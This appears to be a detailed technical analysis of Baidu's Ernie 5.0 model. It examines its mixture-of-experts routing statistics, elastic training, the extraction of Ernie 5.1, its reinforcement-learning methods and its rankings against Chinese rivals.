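Counting how often each expert is chosen also ignores how much it contributes, so an expert with a weight of 0.05 counts as much as one with a weight of 0.5. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026), an analysis of three other models, the weights fell steadily from the top-ranked expert to the last one chosen, and more steeply for text than for image patches. If Ernie behaves similarly, the raw counts overstate the importance of experts that often rank last among those chosen.

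### How much the modalities overlap

For the second analysis, the team listed the 25% of experts that each modality used most and measured the overlap between pairs of modalities. The measure, intersection over union, divides the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, so each list has 16. If text and images share eight experts, the two lists contain 24 different experts, and the overlap is 8/24, or 0.33.

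Two unrelated lists of 16 experts would share four on average, because a quarter of one list would appear on the other by chance. That is an overlap of 4/28, or 0.14. An overlap near 0.14 is therefore no evidence that the model tends to route two modalities to the same experts, and a much lower one means that it tends to route them to different experts.

Text overlapped most with audio, perhaps because so much audio is speech. Its overlap with images and video grew in the deeper layers. The team attributes this to early layers processing features specific to each modality, such as edges in a picture, and later layers processing meaning. There, a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" may need similar processing.

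Other models show a similar change, but it usually reverses at the end. *MoEMB* (2026) examined all 40 MoE layers of a model that turns text and pictures into lists of numbers for search. Text and vision used mostly different experts in the early layers, shared more of them in deeper layers, and separated again in the last layer. Shukor and colleagues also found the most specialisation in the early and final layers. The ERNIE Team's overlap chart covers only three representative layers, so it may miss reversals between them.

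The busiest experts for image understanding overlapped strongly with those for video understanding, and the same was true of image and video generation. But understanding and generation seem to share relatively few of their busiest experts, which fits poorly with the team's argument that each improves the other in a unified model. They could still help each other through the parts of the network that every token uses, such as attention.

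The separation may come from Ernie's design, since the router receives very different kinds of token when the model reads images and when it generates them. In Tong and colleagues' models, which used one visual representation for both tasks, the same experts were often active in both. Their models were much smaller and generated images by diffusion, so this is only weak evidence that understanding and generation don't inherently need different experts.

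### How evenly each modality spreads its tokens

The third analysis used normalised entropy, which measures how evenly a modality's tokens are spread over the experts in a layer:

NE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_N log p_N) / log N

N is the number of experts and pᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i. The result is 1 if every expert gets the same share and 0 if one expert gets everything. With four experts and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, using natural logarithms:

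NE = (0.250 + 0.230 + 0.230 + 0.230) / 1.386 ≈ 0.68

When there are many experts, normalised entropy can be high even if tokens are spread quite unevenly among them. If 128 of 256 experts share the tokens equally and the other 128 get none, the normalised entropy is still log 128 / log 256, or 0.875.

For text, the entropy was high in nearly every layer, with a slight drop in the last. For visual understanding, it was lower in the first and last layers than in the middle. For visual generation and audio, it started moderately high, fell in the next layers, partly recovered, and then declined unevenly towards the end.

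Developers often make a model's earliest layers dense because they expect routing there to be unstable, as DeepSeek did. Ernie's first layer showed no severe imbalance for text, and the team took this as evidence that an MoE layer can work at the start of a model. The entropy doesn't show whether it works better there than a dense layer.

The differences between modalities may partly reflect how much of each was in the training data. The bias method evens out the total load across experts, regardless of modality. Suppose a model has ten experts and its tokens are 90% text and 10% images. If all the images go to one expert and the text is spread evenly over the other nine, every expert gets exactly 10% of the tokens. The normalised entropy is then 0 for images and log 9 / log 10, or 0.95, for text. In this example, text looks evenly spread mainly because there is so much of it. Baidu has not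 published the proportions of its training data, so it is hard to tell how far this applies to Ernie.

### Do the statistics show that sharing works?

The technical report contains no ablation of the shared routing, although its introduction cites "ablation results" as evidence of the routing's effectiveness. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system and measure the difference. To test shared routing, the team would have had to train a similar model with separate experts and compare the two. The report's ablations concern elastic training, and its three routing analyses describe a single trained model.

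The report also claims that shared routing improves performance within single modalities compared with the separate routing of Baidu's earlier models. But Ernie 5.0 is also more than five times larger than Ernie 4.5 and was trained on different data in a different order, so any improvement could come from those differences.

The analyses rule out some failures. The router did not send almost all tokens to a handful of experts, which would have made most of the 2.4 trillion parameters useless. The modalities also shared some experts; otherwise, a common pool would have had little point. But a model could show the same mixture of shared and specialised experts and still do worse than one with separate groups of experts for each modality.

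Spreading work evenly across experts doesn't guarantee better answers. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a small seven-expert model that recognises emotions from words, speech and body movements. In the original version, one or two experts handled most of the examples. A modified version spread the work much more evenly but was no more accurate.

The introduction also says that the experts' specialisation is "primarily shaped by task requirements rather than modality boundaries". The split between understanding and generating pictures fits that description, although the two tasks also use different kinds of token. The experts that work mainly on one modality fit it less well, and the report's discussion describes "pronounced expert specialization across modalities". *MoEMB* found that routing depended far more on the type of input than on the task. Both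 factors probably matter in Ernie, and the analyses do not appear to separate them.

Disabling experts would be more informative than counting them. If disabling the experts used most for images ruined the model's answers about pictures but left its text scores intact, their specialisation would clearly matter. The LIMoE researchers did something similar when they removed all experts except those needed for one modality. Comparing shared and separate experts would require new training runs, but not at Ernie's full size. The ERNIE Team had already trained models with 3.2 billion parameters to test elastic training, and could have compared the two designs at that size.

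## Pre-training and the experiments on smaller models

The ERNIE Team used its 3.2-billion-parameter models to test elastic training, Baidu's method of training smaller models inside a large one during pre-training. The rest of Ernie 5.0's pre-training followed a fairly standard recipe. Baidu has since sold a product made with elastic training, Ernie 5.1.

### The recipe

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes two stages of pre-training. In the first stage, the model trained on sequences of up to 8,000 tokens. The second stage raised the length to 32,000 and then 128,000. Long sequences take a lot of computation because attention compares each token with many others, so developers usually leave them until the model has learned most of what it can from short ones.

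The program updated the parameters after each batch of data. A batch held 14 million tokens at the start and 56 million later. The larger batch is equivalent to 7,000 sequences of 8,000 tokens or about 440 sequences of 128,000. Small batches give the model more updates from the same amount of data, which helps early on, when almost any example shows roughly how the parameters should change. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose from zero to 0.0001 over the first 2,000 updates. It stayed there for the rest of the first stage and fell to 0.00001 in the second.

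The team gives the amount of text only as "trillions" of tokens, which could mean three trillion or thirty. This makes the cost of training Ernie 5.0 hard to estimate. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so with 72 billion active parameters, each trillion tokens would take:

6 × 72 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations

The total could therefore be off by a factor of ten. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) does give a total for a later model, 33.5 trillion tokens.

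The ERNIE Team also retrained the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer encodes text in UTF-16, which takes two bytes for most Chinese characters, while the more common UTF-8 takes three. The team says it also removed benchmark questions from the training data. That would make Ernie's high scores more credible, but outsiders can't check this claim without the data.

### Machinery and chips

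The team trained Ernie 5.0 with PaddlePaddle, Baidu's own software for building neural networks, and did part of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit number format. It split the layers into 12 consecutive groups and spread each group's experts across 64 devices. In the usual arrangement, one full set of experts then takes up 12 × 64 = 768 devices, each holding about 3 billion of the 2.4 trillion parameters. The tokenizers for pictures and sound ran on separate machines, because their workload varies a lot between examples and would have delayed the main network. Another Baidu program, FlashMask, tracked which tokens each token can use. For example, a word can use only earlier words, while the tokens in one grid of an image can all use one another. The team credits FlashMask with making training more than 20% faster.

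The technical report does not name the chips Baidu used, but it mentions GPUs, Nvidia's programming platform CUDA, and DeepEP, a communication library that DeepSeek wrote for Nvidia hardware. Baidu therefore probably used Nvidia chips for at least part of the work, although some other chipmakers offer software that imitates CUDA.

Baidu also designs its own chip, the Kunlun P800. In September 2025, Baidu was experimenting with training new versions of Ernie on it, according to a report by The Information cited in The Standard's *Alibaba, Baidu begin using own chips to train AI models*. At the event on 13 November where Baidu presented the Ernie 5.0 preview, its executive vice-president Shen Dou said that a cluster of 5,000 P800s had trained a multimodal model, according to Liu (2025), in *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year, Plans More Powerful M300*. He did not name the model. It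 was probably not Ernie 5.0, because he would have had good reason to say so at that event. He also said that Baidu was expanding the cluster to more than 10,000 chips to train larger models.

Earlier in 2025, Robin Li announced that Baidu had switched on 30,000 P800 chips. In Samaa TV's *China's Baidu says its Kunlun chip cluster can train DeepSeek-like models*, he said they could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. He was describing what the cluster could do, and Ernie 5.0 is several times larger than such models.

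At Baidu's 2026 developer conference, Shen said that a cluster made up entirely of Kunlun chips had finished training an "important version" of Ernie 5.1, according to the news site Coinlive. He gave an effective training rate of 97%, which presumably means that faults and restarts took up 3% of the time. He also said that clusters of 10,000 chips ran at more than 85% of the speed they would reach if the chips were perfectly coordinated.

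Even if all of this is accurate, it reveals little about which chips Baidu used to train Ernie 5.0. Ernie 5.1 started from parameters already trained for Ernie 5.0, so the Kunlun cluster may have done only the much smaller amount of later training. However, Shen said in November that P800s already handled the vast majority of Baidu's *inference*, the running of finished models, so they may well have run Ernie 5.0 for users.

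### Training small models inside a large one

Ernie 5.0 needs at least 30 large accelerators just to hold its weights, so a company with fewer needs a smaller model. Developers usually make one from a large model by pruning or distillation. In *pruning*, they remove the least useful parts of the finished model and train the rest a little longer to recover lost performance. In *distillation*, they train a small model to imitate the large one's outputs. If the large model, asked for the capital of Peru, gives "Lima" a probability of 0.95 and "Cusco" 0.02, the small model learns to give similar probabilities. It learns more from these than it would from the correct answer alone.

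The ERNIE Team objected that both methods require an extra stage with its own software and computing costs, and that developers have to repeat this stage for every size they want. Elastic training moves some of the work into pre-training. The program makes the model smaller in three ways, each for only a minority of the training examples:

| What the program reduces | Share of training at full size | What a smaller version saves |
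|---|---|---|
| Depth: the number of layers | 75% | Memory and computation |
| Width: the number of experts in each layer | 80% | Memory |
| Sparsity: the number of experts used per token (k) | 80% | Computation |

All the versions share the same parameters. If the program leaves out the tenth layer, the eleventh learns to work with the ninth layer's output. If it leaves out half the experts in a layer, the router sends some tokens to experts it would normally pass over, and those experts learn to process them. If the team later removes layers or experts permanently, the remaining parts will already have had some training without them.

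The full model pays for this with some of its own training. If the program makes the three choices independently, the share of examples on which the complete model trains is:

0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.48

So more than half of the examples would train a model that is smaller in at least one respect.

The team argues against pruning and distillation but did not compare elastic training with either. The practical difference may also be smaller than the team suggests, because in its own large test the extracted smaller model needed further training, as a pruned model does. Elastic training also has to be planned before pre-training starts, so it can't help a company that already has a large model and wants a smaller one. Its main advantage is that one training run can produce models of several sizes.

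### Tests on a small model

The team first tried each kind of elasticity separately on a model with 16 layers, 64 experts and a k of 8. The model had 3.2 billion parameters, 454 million of them active, and was trained on 250 billion tokens.

The team measured the *validation loss*, the average penalty for predicting text that the model had not seen in training. The penalty is a negative logarithm, so a loss of 1.945 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of:

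e^(−1.945) ≈ 0.143, or 14.3%

If the loss rises by 0.01, this typical probability falls by about 1% of its value, for instance from 14.3% to 14.2%. The last column of the table gives the change in this probability compared with the ordinary model in the same experiment:

| Training | Size when tested | Validation loss | Change in typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 layers | 1.945 | – |
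| Elastic depth | 16 layers | 1.941 | +0.4% |
| Elastic depth | 12 layers | 2.137 | −17.5% |
| Ordinary | 64 experts | 1.957 | – |
| Elastic width | 64 experts | 1.964 | −0.7% |
| Elastic width | 32 experts | 2.218 | −23.0% |
| Ordinary | k = 8 | 1.945 | – |
| Elastic sparsity | k = 8 | 1.969 | −2.4% |
| Elastic sparsity | k = 4 | 1.971 | −2.6% |
| Elastic sparsity | k = 2 | 2.003 | −5.6% |
| Elastic sparsity | k = 1 | 2.175 | −20.5% |

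The team concluded that elastic depth slightly improved the full model, perhaps because occasionally leaving out layers stopped the model from depending too much on any one of them. The evidence for this is weak. The ordinary model scored 1.957 in the width experiment and 1.945 in the other two, although the report describes the same setup for all three. Either the setups differed in a way the team didn't mention, or two runs of the same training can end 0.012 apart. If the gap was due to chance, the 0.004 improvement from elastic depth and the 0.007 worsening from elastic width are both too small to distinguish from chance. Elastic sparsity worsened the score by 0.024, twice the gap between the two ordinary models, so its effect is more likely to be real.

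The smaller versions varied much more. Reducing k from 8 to 4 made almost no difference to the model trained with elastic sparsity, and reducing it to 2 did only modest damage. Removing a quarter of the layers or half of the experts was far more harmful. The 12-layer version's extra loss of 0.192 per token adds up to 1.92 over ten tokens. Since e^(−1.92) is about 0.15, that version would typically give a correct ten-token passage about a seventh of the probability that the ordinary model gives it.

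The 12-layer version had very little training of its own, which may explain much of this. Only 20% of the examples used a reduced depth, which ranged from 1 to 15 layers. If all 15 depths were used equally often, the 12-layer version was trained on about 3.3 billion of the 250 billion tokens.

The experiments lack two comparisons. A 12-layer model trained separately on the same data would show how good a model of that size can be. An ordinary 16-layer model, cut to 12 layers without any elastic training, would show how much the method helps. The good result for k also lacks a comparison with an ordinary model. In other models, the lowest-ranked of the chosen experts contribute little to the output, so an ordinary model might also do nearly as well with a k of 4.

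It is also unclear how well these experiments represent Ernie 5.0, which uses all three kinds of elasticity together. The small model used 14% of its parameters for each token, compared with less than 3% for Ernie 5.0. The report's description of the method says that the full depth is trained 75% of the time, but its section on the experiments gives 80% and describes this as consistent with Ernie 5.0. The difference probably has little effect on the results, but one figure must be wrong or refer to a different version.

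### Tests on a version of Ernie 5.0

The team then tested elastic training at full scale on an experimental version, ERNIE 5.0-Exp. It first cut k in the finished model to a quarter of its normal value, without further training. Separately, it extracted a smaller model from the experimental base model, with fewer layers, fewer experts and a lower k. This model had 35.8% of the total parameters and 53.7% of the active ones. The team put it through its own later stages of pre-training and post-training, using the same data and methods as for the full model.

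| Benchmark | What it tests | Full model | k cut to 25% | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | 95.00 | 94.10 | about 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 73.35 | 70.70 | 70.93 |
| TAU2 | Customer service with tools | 79.35 | 77.34 | 77.23 |
| MMMU | University-level questions with pictures | 74.11 | 73.78 | 75.11 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with pictures | 83.70 | 84.90 | 84.50 |
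| VisualPuzzle | Visual logic puzzles | 59.93 | 57.98 | 60.39 |
| SimpleVQA | Factual questions about pictures | 63.40 | 62.19 | 62.86 |
| Average | | 75.55 | 74.43 | 75.17 |

Cutting k made the model produce text more than 15% faster and lowered its average score by 1.1 points. The gain in speed seems small for a model that runs only a quarter as many experts per token. Suppose that running the experts originally took a share s of the time, and that this part fell by three quarters. A speed-up of 15% then means:

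1 − 0.75s = 1/1.15, so s ≈ 0.17

On that assumption, the experts took up only about 17% of the time, and the rest went on things a lower k doesn't change, such as attention. The experts' share may instead have been larger but not shrunk in proportion to k. A server usually handles many users at once, and their tokens go to different experts, so it may still have to read most of the experts from memory. Either way, a lower k doesn't reduce the number of accelerators needed to store the model.

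The smaller model is more useful for that. If the experimental version was as large as the released one, the smaller model has:

0.358 × 2,400 billion ≈ 860 billion parameters

Fewer than 39 billion of the model's parameters are active. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fit on 11 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, instead of 30. It is still a very large model, somewhat bigger than DeepSeek V3.2.

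The smaller model's average was only 0.4 points below the full model's, but its score fell by 2.4 points in programming and 2.1 in customer service. It gained on three of the four picture tests, which make up more than half of the average. Any one of these changes could be due to chance. Still, a business that wanted an agent or a coding assistant should expect to lose more than 0.4 points.

None of the seven benchmarks tests factual recall in text, where a smaller model would probably lose the most because it can store fewer facts. Factual recall is also where Ernie 5.0 did best against its rivals. The smaller model lost only half a point on SimpleVQA, which is mildly reassuring, but a SimpleQA score would have been much better evidence. The team also reported no results for audio, video or image generation.

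The Ernie 5.0 that Baidu released outscored the experimental version on five of the six of these benchmarks that also appear in Baidu's main results, including VisualPuzzle (by 4.9 points) and SimpleVQA (by 4.2). It is unclear whether the smaller model would have improved as much with the same extra work.

The most important missing comparison is again with a model of equal size trained from scratch. If a new 860-billion-parameter model trained on the same data had averaged 77, extracting one from Ernie would save money but give a somewhat worse model. If it had averaged 74, the extracted model would have benefited from being trained as part of the larger one. The test shows that Baidu could make a model with about a third of the parameters that was nearly as good on these benchmarks. It doesn't show how much elastic training contributed, because the later training may have restored most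 of the quality lost in extraction, as it would for a pruned model.

### How Baidu made Ernie 5.1

Baidu says it extracted Ernie 5.1, released in May 2026, from Ernie 5.0. According to The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*, Baidu chose what it considered the best configuration from the family of models trained inside Ernie 5.0. i-SCOOP's *Ernie 5.1 from Baidu cuts compute costs while chasing top AI models* cites Baidu's release for the claim that the company did not train Ernie 5.1 from scratch.

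Ernie 5.1 has about a third of Ernie 5.0's total parameters (roughly 800 billion) and half of its active ones (fewer than 36 billion). The smaller model in the February report has nearly the same proportions, so Baidu may well have used the same configuration or a similar one. Baidu took Ernie 5.1's parameters from Ernie 5.0 and used distillation only later, in post-training, to combine the skills of several specialised versions. The Decoder's description of Ernie 5.1 as "distilled" from Ernie 5.0 is therefore misleading.

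Baidu's best-known claim about Ernie 5.1 is that its pre-training cost 6% as much as that of industry models of similar scale (CnTechPost, *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6%*, 2026). If a comparable model were trained on 30 trillion tokens, for example, 6% of its cost would pay for 1.8 trillion tokens of further training at the same size, a plausible amount for adapting an extracted model. But neither article names the models in the comparison or explains how Baidu calculated their costs, which rival companies rarely publish.

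The 6% also leaves out the cost of pre-training Ernie 5.0, without which there would have been nothing to extract. Suppose that training a model of Ernie 5.1's size from scratch costs 100 units. Ernie 5.0 uses about twice as many active parameters per token, so training it on the same data costs about 200. The two models together then cost:

- trained separately: 200 + 100 = 300
- with Ernie 5.1 extracted: 200 + 6 = 206

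On these assumptions, Baidu saved about 31% on the pair, not 94%. The saving would grow if Baidu extracted more models from the same run. The 6% is still the relevant figure for a company that already has Ernie 5.0 and is deciding whether to make a smaller version. But it isn't evidence that elastic training is better than pruning, since pruning also starts from an already trained model.

Baidu pre-trained its next smaller model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, from scratch instead of extracting it from Ernie 5.0. It released the model, which has 280 billion parameters, on 5 November 2026. The model has new kinds of attention and several routers in each MoE layer. Elastic training can remove layers and experts from an existing model but can't give it a new design, so Baidu had to pay for another full pre-training run.

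## Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Ernie 5.0's weakness in competition problems probably comes from post-training. The ERNIE Team post-trained the model in the same two stages as Ernie 4.5. Supervised fine-tuning first trained it to follow instructions and reason at length. Reinforcement learning then trained it on reasoning, following instructions and using tools, with automatic checkers, called *verifiers*, scoring its answers.

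### How better answers become more likely

Baidu built on two published methods, GRPO and GSPO. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, describe both, and developed the second for Alibaba's Qwen models. In each, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

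A is the answer's *advantage*. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the verifier scores the two correct ones 1 and the rest 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

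The ERNIE Team lists three difficulties with reinforcement learning for Ernie 5.0. Generating the answers is slow and takes a lot of computation. The program that generates the answers and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, which is a worse problem in a very sparse model. Training on many tasks and modalities at once is also more complicated than training on mathematics or code alone. The team also had to deal with a weakness of all group methods. If a question is so hard that all eight answers fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

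The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes four remedies. It includes training curves for one of them, but it doesn't compare benchmark scores with and without any of the four, so most of the evidence comes from tests of similar methods elsewhere.

### Working ahead while long answers finish

The team writes that generating answers takes more than 90% of the time in reinforcement learning. This is probably a general figure rather than a measurement of Ernie, because Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, had given it in almost the same words. The share can be much lower. In *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the Ling Team describes how it trained Ring-1T, an open reasoning model with a trillion parameters. It made generation about 2.5 times faster, which made each whole training step about 1.5 times faster. If generation originally took a share s of the time, and nothing else changed:

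1 − s + s/2.5 = 1/1.5, so s ≈ 0.56

Some of the training time is lost because machines that finish their answers early stand idle until the longest one is done. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, more than half of the answers ended within a few thousand tokens, but a few ran close to the limit of 32,768.

Suppose each update uses two answers to easy questions, which take one minute each, and two answers to hard questions, which take 10 minutes each. If the program waits for all four answers, it makes an update every 10 minutes.

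APRIL starts more answers than it needs and trains on the first ones to finish. If it starts eight answers, four to easy questions and four to hard ones, it can make its first update after one minute, but that update contains only answers to easy questions. It saves the unfinished answers and continues them later. Since it discards nothing, half of the training is still on hard questions in the long run, but individual updates may contain too few or too many of them.

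Baidu's *unbiased replay buffer* also starts all eight answers, but assigns four to each update in advance. The first update comes after 10 minutes, with two easy and two hard answers. The second can follow at once, because its answers are ready too. The program therefore makes two balanced updates in about half the usual time, if the machines can write eight answers as quickly as four. However, the answers in the second update came from the model as it was before the first. A bigger buffer would leave the machines idle less often but make some answers more out of date.

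The bias that Baidu wanted to avoid is real. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also describes short answers dominating the first batches, and DeepSeek's remedies include discarding some of those answers. It is unclear whether the bias does much harm. Zhou and colleagues compared APRIL with ordinary training in 12 experiments on small models and mathematics problems. APRIL generated tokens 22.5% faster on average, and accuracy rose in eight experiments and fell in four. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on average, but most of that gain came from two experiments. The Ling Team's faster method also trains on whichever answers finish first, and the team's models did about as well as with ordinary training.

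Ernie's training covered a wider range of tasks, so swings in difficulty might matter more. Even so, Baidu's buffer looks like a sensible but unproven precaution.

### When two programs disagree

Developers use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the model. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently. In an MoE model, a tiny difference can make the router choose another expert, which changes the calculations in later layers. As a result, the training program may give a token a probability of 0.02 when the generating program gave it 0.20.

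The usual measure of this disagreement is a ratio for each token:

k = probability in the training program / probability in the generating program

The Ling Team's method, IcePop, multiplies a token's effect on training by k, but drops the token if k is outside set limits. For Ring-1T, the limits were 0.5 and 5. The token in the example has a k of 0.1, so IcePop would drop it.

GSPO deals with a different change, the one between the model that wrote an answer and the model after further updates. It gives the whole answer a single weight:

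s = (P_new(answer) / P_old(answer))^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens. Zheng and colleagues argue that because the verifier rewards whole answers, training should weight whole answers too. GSPO also stops an answer from pushing the model further once s has moved too far from 1 in the rewarded direction, which is known as clipping.

The ERNIE Team first combined the two methods by applying IcePop's limits to whole answers, using the geometric mean of k over the tokens. This led to what the team calls *entropy collapse*. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities. If it falls too early, the model settles on one way of answering. All eight answers may be nearly the same and get the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. (The team also uses the term for a sharp rise in entropy.) The team blamed the whole-answer limits for removing many low-entropy answers, which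 are those the model was confident about.

The revised version applies the limits to single tokens and keeps the weight for the whole answer. In simplified form, without the clipping:

effect of a token = k × s × A if k is within the limits, and 0 otherwise

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with k values of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is (1.2 × 1.0 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.49. With a lower limit of 0.5, the first version throws away the whole answer, but the revised version drops only the third token. In a real answer of several thousand tokens, one such token would barely change the mean, so the number of answers lost depends heavily on the limits, which Baidu has not published.

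This is the remedy for which Baidu gives training curves. They show entropy collapsing early with the first version, while the revised version trains stably. That is reasonable evidence that the revision fixed a problem the team had created by combining the methods. But the curves don't compare the revised version with ordinary IcePop or GSPO, so they don't show that Baidu needed to combine them.

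The team also says the method adjusts to the "modality sensitivity" of the training, although nothing in the formula depends on modality. Baidu reduced the disagreement in other ways too, by using the same 8-bit calculations in both programs and having the training program reuse the experts chosen during generation. Some of the stability of Ernie's training probably came from these measures.

Tests elsewhere support dropping single tokens more clearly than they support weighting whole answers. When the Ling Team trained Ring-1T with GRPO alone, the gap between the two programs grew quickly, and IcePop largely stopped this. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that the learning curves for GSPO with and without its whole-answer weights mostly overlapped on a 30-billion-parameter MoE model. This is not surprising, since Zheng and colleagues set the clipping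 limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, so most of the weights must have been almost exactly 1. GSPO's benefit may come mainly from clipping.

A later comparison covers more methods. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained three MoE models on school mathematics problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. These are the average scores, in percent:

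| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| GSPO | 28.90 | 36.47 | 69.23 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

CIS, the researchers' own method, caps k instead of dropping the token, with a tighter cap for tokens that the model is confident about. IcePop did better than no correction on all three models. GSPO did so on two, but left the first model no better than it was before reinforcement learning. The researchers did not test Baidu's combination, and even their largest model is far smaller than Ernie 5.0, so the results are only a rough guide to what would work best for it.

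### Less training on mastered questions

Baidu's third remedy is to give less weight to answers to questions the model has already mastered. When the model's success rate on a question is above one threshold and the entropy of the answer is below another, the answer's weight falls from 1 to 1 − α, where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 removes the answer completely.

GRPO and GSPO already do some of this. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. If seven are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.38, while the wrong one has −2.65. Baidu's mask therefore matters mainly for questions that the model usually, but not always, gets right.

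As printed, however, the formula also reduces the weight of wrong answers the model was confident in. That would be a bad idea, because confident mistakes on familiar questions are well worth correcting. The team calls the method a "positive sample mask", so it probably applies the mask only to correct answers and left this condition out of the formula.

Other experiments support the general idea. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and reports that changing their weight controls it. *UloRL* (2025) describes a narrower mask, which skips tokens in correct answers if the model already gave them a probability above 99%. Entropy fell during ordinary training of three models but rose with the mask. Unlike Baidu's method, neither tracks how well the model does on each question, so the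 best thresholds remain unclear.

### Hints that may never disappear

The fourth remedy is for questions that are too hard to produce any correct answers. The program adds the beginning of a worked line of reasoning to the question, and the model has to finish it. If two of the eight answers now succeed, the advantages are no longer zero and the model can learn. The program then reveals less and less of the reasoning:

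p = p₀ × exp(−γ × t × pass)

Here p is the share revealed, p₀ the share at the start, γ the rate of decay and t the number of training iterations so far. "Pass" is the model's pass@k on the question after supervised fine-tuning, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Baidu has not published its settings, but with p₀ = 50% and γ = 0.01 the schedule would be:

| Initial pass@k | At the start | After 100 iterations | After 500 | After 1,000 |
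|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 45% | 30% | 18% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the model never solved a question at the start, pass is 0 for that question, so the exponent stays at zero and the model always gets the full hint. But according to the text, the model moves on to working entirely by itself, so either the formula is incomplete or the hardest questions never lost their hints. Baidu could have set a minimum value for pass, but with the numbers above, even a minimum of 0.01 would leave the hint at 45% after 1,000 iterations.

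Keeping a hint in place throughout training can be a problem because users don't supply one. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a hint can produce a learning signal without improving the answers the model gives unaided. For example, a model might learn to finish a proof from the halfway point but still be unable to find the first step.

The schedule is also less adaptive than its name, "adaptive hint-based reinforcement learning", suggests, because it depends on how hard a question was at the start and doesn't account for whether the model has since learned to solve it. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more direct rule, which gives hints only when every answer in a group fails. A question then loses its hint as soon as the model can sometimes solve it without help.

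Fading hints were not new either. *ADHint* (2025), which came out two months before Baidu's report, already lists earlier methods that reduce hints over time. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) varies the amount revealed much more widely, from 20% of a reference solution to all of it. When the hint is the whole solution, the model only has to check it.

### The combined result

Ernie scored much higher after post-training than the base model did, but that gain includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning as well as all four remedies. A comparison with Ring-1T is slightly more informative, because the Ling Team used IcePop without Baidu's changes and trained on the answers that finished first. In the Ling Team's own tests, Ring-1T scored 93.4% on AIME 2025 and 86.7% on HMMT 2025, about 4 and 7 points more than Ernie scored in Baidu's tests. Ring-1T has less than half of Ernie's reported parameters.

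Baidu's changes may still have helped Ernie, since the two models learned from different data and Ernie also had to handle images and sound. But the changes were evidently not necessary for good results in competition mathematics, where automatic verifiers work especially well.

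## Chinese competitors, users and later Ernie models

Ernie 5.0 had other Chinese rivals besides Ring-1T. In the hundred days after ERNIE-5.0-0110 joined LMArena's text ranking, five other Chinese companies entered new flagship models. Ernie lost its lead among the Chinese models after about a month.

### A month in first place

The entry dates below come from Arena's changelog, and the March scores from CodeSOTA's copy of the ranking:

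| Model | Company | Joined | Score or place at entry | Score in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 5.0 (0110) | Baidu | 14 January | 1,460 points | 1,452 ±5 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 27 January | 1,452 points at most by 11 February | 1,453 ±5 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 11 February | 1,452 points | 1,455 ±6 |
| Dola Seed 2.0 preview | ByteDance | 15 February | 6th place | 1,462 ±6 |
| Qwen3.5 Max preview | Alibaba | 19 March | 1,464 points | 1,464 ±9 |
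| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 23 April | – | – |

Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that GLM-5 entered in 11th place overall and first among open models. Kimi K2.5 also has open weights, so it can't have scored more than GLM-5's 1,452 points that day.

GLM-5 may already have caught up with Ernie. On 15 January Ernie was eighth with 1,460 points. By 11 February two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered the ranking above it, so if the older scores had stayed the same, Ernie would have been tenth, GPT-5.1 (High) 11th and GLM-5 12th. But GLM-5 was 11th, so at least one of the models ahead of it had slipped, and Ernie is an obvious candidate. Arena, quoted by longform.social (2026), put GLM-5 on a par with GPT-5.1 (High) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and called it the best open model. Arena didn't call it the best Chinese model, which weakly suggests that Ernie was still just ahead.

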